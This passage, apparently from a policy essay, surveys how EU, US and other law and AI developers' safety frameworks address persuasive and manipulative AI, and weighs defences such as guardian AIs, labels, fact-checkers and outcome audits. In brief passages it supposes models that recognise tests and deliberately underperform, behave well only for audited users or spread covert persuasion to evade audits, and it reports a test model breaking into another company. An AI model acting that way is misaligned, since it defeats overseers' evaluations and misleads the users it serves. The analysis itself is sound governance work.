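The Commission's impact assessment included an option to ban personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but the proposal's article on advertising does not include this ban. According to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), the proposal does address AI agents that act on people's behalf. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough where such agents are involved. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the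 text, and companies would then have twelve months to comply. Like the directive, the proposal would cover only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not apply to a political campaign's agent.

### The United States

The United States has no federal law specifically against manipulative AI. Its main consumer protection rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. An assistant that presents paid recommendations as neutral advice fits this description well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

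The rule also makes companies' promises partly enforceable. OpenAI could openly change its policy of keeping advertisers out of ChatGPT's answers, but secretly breaking it while still publicizing it would be a fairly standard case of deception. The same might apply to a company that sold its assistant as politically neutral but secretly told it to take sides.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no wider benefit outweighs. The FTC accepted in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The harm done by the shop that costs 410,000 customers €2 each could therefore meet this standard more easily than the AI Act's, which requires significant harm to individuals. The FTC would still have to show that customers could not reasonably have avoided the loss, for example by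 reading other reviews.

Several states require bots to identify themselves. A California law that took effect in 2019 forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine passed a law in 2025 against commercial chatbots that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human. Both laws allow bots that disclose what they are. As with Article 50, the user learns that the speaker is an AI but not necessarily whose interests it serves.

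More than half the states also regulate AI in political messages. Most of these laws cover deepfakes, such as a false recording of a candidate, and either require a label or ban the material shortly before an election. A chatbot that argues for lower taxes in its own words does not fake anything, so the deepfake laws do not apply to it. Courts may also overturn these laws. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content for violating the First Amendment.

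The consent rule for AI telephone calls comes from a 1991 law that restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The Federal Communications Commission decided in February 2024 that AI voices count as artificial. A 2025 Supreme Court decision allows lower courts to interpret the law for themselves, so a campaign could still challenge the rule. The rule mostly does not cover text messages. In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowly defined the automatic dialling systems that require consent, and software that texts people from a list of voters usually does not meet that definition. This may help explain why campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI agents that text.

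American law is unlikely to ban a campaign's AI agent for being too persuasive. The First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, and courts uphold restrictions on its content only when they are narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. This protection can extend to false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Paid persuaders are protected too. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Court rejected a Colorado ban on paying people to collect signatures for ballot measures, because their conversations with voters were political speech.

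The objection that an AI has no right to free speech is weaker when a chatbot works for a campaign, because the campaign is speaking through a tool, as it does when it prints a leaflet. Voters also have an interest in hearing what the campaign has to say. The objection has some support from a case against the company Character.AI, in which a federal judge in 2025 was not prepared, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

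Advertising has less constitutional protection than political speech. The government can ban misleading advertisements and require factual disclosures, and it needs a weaker justification to restrict truthful advertisements. American law, like European law, therefore treats the shopping assistant more strictly than the political one, though for a different reason. European law is less strict about the political assistant because the AI Act's list of harms does not fit a changed vote, and American law is less strict because the Constitution limits the regulation of political speech.

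### Rules of a different kind

Some countries go beyond requiring disclosure. South Korea bans realistic deepfakes from election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labelled. Brazil's electoral court allowed campaigns in the 2024 local elections to use labelled chatbots, but not to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A campaign therefore could not legally offer every voter a private chat with an imitation of its candidate.

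China directly regulates AI's capacity to influence the public. Under rules in force since 2023, providers of generative AI that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The AI's output must uphold "core socialist values". The rules constrain companies that want to change the public's mind, but they also help the state decide what AI systems may argue. They offer citizens no protection when the state uses AI to persuade them.

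### What a law-abiding agent could still do

A campaign's agent that obeyed all the European and American rules would probably lose little of its persuasive power. It would have to say that it was an AI, name the party that paid for it, avoid sensitive profiling and make only true claims. But Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved voters who knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and false claims gave chatbots no clear advantage. The AI's lead over elite debaters seems to have come mostly from how much it could write, and none of these laws limits how many claims a persuader can make.

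*Beyond Accuracy* makes the related criticism that the AI Act does not cover output that is accurate but misleading. This is a fair criticism of the Act but not of European law as a whole, because consumer law already covers misleading presentations of correct facts. The gap is widest in politics, where no similar rule exists.

It is not obvious that lawmakers should close this gap. A free society normally wants its politicians to make many true claims in the open, and a limit on claims would also restrict a well-informed volunteer. The Supreme Court rejected the simplest justification for such a limit in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. McKenna's worry about a skewed supply of arguments concerns this kind of imbalance.

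Better disclosure would be easier to defend. The present rules mostly require that people be told they are talking to an AI, which does not seem to protect them much. A duty to name the client and its aim at the start of each conversation might achieve more, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning of bias reduced ChatGPT's influence. However, it would also make truthful arguments less persuasive.

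The law could ban conflicts of interest in advice about purchases. EU investment law already forbids human advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. A similar rule for AI assistants would have stopped the bookshop from selling recommendations, and regulators would not have to decide whether each description was manipulative. The rule would not help with a campaign's agent, which never claims to be independent.

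## Limits set by developers and defences proposed by researchers

A campaign's agent could obey European and American law and still keep most of its persuasive power, so stricter limits would have to come from the companies that build the models. These companies test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but they disagree about whether persuasion is one of them.

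### OpenAI's abandoned thresholds

OpenAI treated persuasion as a dangerous ability until April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model by the level of human persuasion the model could supply at almost no cost.

| Level | How well the model persuades | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
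| Medium | As well as typical human writing, or a chat with a random person | Like hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | As well as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Well enough to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could not develop it further if it still rated "critical". In 2024, OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and the later model o1 "medium". In one test, people compared the models' replies to posts on r/ChangeMyView with replies from the forum's users, and judged the models' replies more persuasive roughly 80% to 90% of the time.

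Newer models are harder to place. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes contests in which 48% of listeners who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. That is well above OpenAI's "medium" level and far below "critical". It is unclear whether it counts as "high", because OpenAI did not define a country-wide change agent, and people who change opinion across a country usually have fame and an organisation behind them as well as good arguments.

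OpenAI then dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions from society as a whole. The company would instead rely on rules for its models and customers, and on investigating misuse.

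Persuasion meets most of these criteria better than that conclusion implies. Researchers routinely measure it. A harm also counts as new if it has only become cheaper to cause, as with holding a private conversation with every voter. An election result stands for years, even if the opinions behind it soon fade. Severity is the hardest criterion to meet, because a company that swings an election may do so without killing anyone or destroying anything. The AI Act's ban on manipulation has much the same gap.

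*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes critics who thought the change was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its term for risks that need more study before it can track them.

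A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that its harms are vaguer than those of a chemical attack. The defence is partly right, because a test before release can measure how strongly a model persuades people who agree to talk to it, but not how many people will agree to. This is a good reason to add monitoring after release, but not to stop testing beforehand.

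OpenAI announced another rewrite of the framework in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that hacking prompted the change. An unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical one. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. A company that accepts this much extra computing to catch hacking would find it hard to argue that monitoring for manipulation requires too much.

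### Google's threshold and its tests

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction that September by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The company set a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory", but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the version of that April, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk.

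*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read information cards instead. Everyone rated their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had chances to act on them, including with money.

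The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to slanted information, not the whole effect of persuasion. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries, so a developer cannot assume that a test result on British politics holds for Indian pensions.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Software that scans for guilt-tripping or false urgency could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

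Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its critical capability levels. The definition of the level for harmful manipulation sets no numerical threshold for "substantially" changing people's beliefs and behaviour. Researchers also cannot ethically talk volunteers into serious harm, so they have to extrapolate from mild cases. A far more capable model would be even harder to assess if it could recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

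Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but set no threshold for persuasion because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final code requires signatories to assess their most capable models for the risk of harmful manipulation, as well as risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

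Persuasion therefore returned to OpenAI's rules in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about the company's legal obligations. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. It describes three levels of ability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A model could therefore become far more persuasive without reaching any level at which OpenAI has promised to act. The European Commission has yet to say whether this is enough.

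A developer's monitoring is more likely to expose covert campaigns run by its customers than campaigns it runs itself. OpenAI, for example, can notice a hundred accounts that post for the same hidden client, but it is much less likely to report them if it is the client.

### Rules for political customers

OpenAI forbids customers from using its models for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. A campaign may now ask Claude to draft a speech, but not to choose which voters get which message.

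In the best-known enforcement against an American campaign group, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot in January 2024. Supporters of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips had commissioned the chatbot to imitate him. But most of the cases OpenAI publicises involve covert foreign operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes how the company banned accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel, whose "sovereignty" index flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

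The models do little to enforce the rules. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models argued for the political position they were given in almost every conversation. A developer must therefore detect a campaign from its account details or traffic, and it can see neither if the campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Usage policies also bind only customers, so a ban on lobbying would not apply to a developer that told its own assistant to argue for lighter regulation of AI.

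### Guardian AIs and special interfaces

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people should interact with extremely persuasive AI only through a "guardian AI" or a special interface. The guardian would evaluate the other system's arguments on the user's behalf.

A guardian might not need to be as clever as the persuader. The car dealer had to search eight selections of facts for the one that would sell the car. A guardian that knew about the respray would only have to mention it, and the buyer's confidence would fall from 60% back to 50%. Most of all, the guardian needs the dealer's information, which the dealer may not share.

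The AI would also have to be loyal. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people would struggle to verify this, especially if the AI could think strategically. They suggest that ordinary users could rely on trusted experts who have each checked an AI system, and accept a conclusion when those systems agree. This gives little protection if the systems all come from a few developers with the same interests.

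A guardian could easily suppress honest arguments as well. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, and that the guardian flags 90% of these and 10% of the honest ones. It will issue 45 correct warnings and 95 mistaken ones. Users who heed every warning will miss 95 honest messages, and users who notice the mistakes may start to ignore the guardian.

Bostrom and Shulman do not specify what a special interface would look like. One possibility is a fixed form that shows each claim with its source and removes flattery, emotional language and references to the user. The table that countered sponsored recommendations in twelve models worked somewhat like this. But facts and evidence seem to account for most of the persuasion in current experiments, so a form that keeps them would keep most of the persuasion too. A much more capable system would presumably be better at choosing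 persuasive facts. The form would also make honest advice worse in some cases, for instance when a frightened patient needs an explanation more than a list.

### Holding back extreme persuasion

Bostrom and Shulman also propose restricting the most persuasive systems until society has more precise defences. This is the only defence here that does not require anyone to resist the system, since the public would never talk to it. But somebody has to discover that the system is dangerous, and its testers would be the first people it could persuade. Its owner would also have to accept the restriction, even though the owner might gain the most from using the system.

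A developer can't simply remove a model's ability to persuade, because a model that can explain a cancer treatment clearly to a worried patient can also explain a tax cut to a doubtful voter. Limits on use are therefore more practical than limits on skill. A developer could bar a model from advertising and political campaigns but let doctors use it. Even this would block some honest arguments, including those of a charity with a good cause and no money for canvassers.

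### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers must put their patients' and clients' interests before their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data, and he calls these companies "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a broader duty of loyalty, under which a company may not use people's data or design its products in ways that conflict with those people's interests. A company under such a duty could not sell its assistant's recommendations or use the assistant to steer users towards the company's politics.

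Some evidence from finance suggests that loyalty rules work. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American states with different rules for advisers who sell annuities, a retirement product. Where advisers owed customers a fiduciary duty, risk-adjusted returns were a quarter of a percentage point higher, a modest gain that adds up over a working life.

Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that a duty of loyalty to users would change much in technology companies. Directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from the practices that the new duty would restrict. Courts would also need to recognise disloyal advice. They could do so when an assistant recommends the pension with the highest fees, but a very capable assistant could favour its owner in ways that always had a plausible justification. The duty would still weaken the incentive to do this, because a company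 could not lawfully sell that influence to advertisers.

A loyalty rule would cover only a person's own adviser, so it wouldn't restrict most honest argument. It also wouldn't restrain a campaign's agent, which represents the campaign rather than the voter. The rule is hard to apply to politics because, although a loyal assistant can compare pensions by their fees, it can't decide which party serves a voter's interests without making judgements that the voter should make.

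### Slower and shorter messages

Regulators could limit how fast an AI replies and how much it writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, but it still shifted people's views by nearly ten points, about 70% of its effect without the limits. A campaign could make up the difference by holding about 43% more conversations, which costs little when the software runs each one without staff.

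Slowing AI also removes honest information, and at that speed a six-turn conversation involves more than nine minutes of waiting. Few people would accept this from an assistant that helps with homework or medical questions, so the limit would have to apply only to attempts to persuade. Someone would have to define and detect those attempts. A far more capable system might lose less of its persuasive power, since it could fit its best argument into a short first message.

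### Labels and fact-checkers

A label saying that AI wrote a message is easy to add, but experiments have not found that it makes the message less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an expert AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

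A reader who responds to the evidence in a message has little reason to care what wrote it, so authorship labels barely weaken honest arguments. For the same reason, they offer almost no protection against a highly capable persuader. Labels added by developers may still help indirectly by making AI-written text easier for a guardian or a researcher to find.

Fact-checking assistants instead target the content of an agent's claims. Suppose an agent makes 37 claims in a conversation and 81% of them are accurate, as in the *Levers* study. A perfect checker would remove seven false claims and leave 30 true ones. The rough relationship between claims and persuasion in the contests with experts suggests that this would reduce the agent's effect by only about half a point out of 14. The reduction might be larger if listeners stopped trusting the agent after seeing it corrected seven times.

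Real checkers make mistakes. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but people became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a superintelligent persuader could avoid false claims altogether, or make claims that no checker could verify or refute.

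### Outside audits

Auditors could read an assistant's system prompt, examine a sample of its conversations and compare its answers with and without that prompt. The New York Times did part of this with Grok's published prompts. Audits do not directly restrict anyone's speech, but reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy.

Reading prompts and transcripts would become less useful as models improved. An owner can train a bias into a model without mentioning it in the prompt. A capable system could also spread its persuasion over hundreds of conversations, each innocent on its own. If manipulative techniques are a poor predictor of how much people are persuaded, an auditor could study the transcripts closely and still miss the effect.

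A better audit would measure the assistant's effect on users. The company would give a random group of users a different assistant for some months, and the auditor would survey that group and a group using the usual assistant on issues in which the company has an interest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference on a yes-or-no question, the auditor would need about 39,000 people in each group. That is a tiny share of a billion users, but more than an outsider could easily recruit without the company's help.

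This kind of audit would hold up best against a system far cleverer than its overseers, because the auditor can detect a shift in opinion without understanding how the system caused it. The auditor would have to hide which users were in the survey, or the assistant could behave well only with them. A shift alone would not prove manipulation, because accurate answers about vaccines would also change users' minds, so the auditor would still have to find out whether those users had become better informed.
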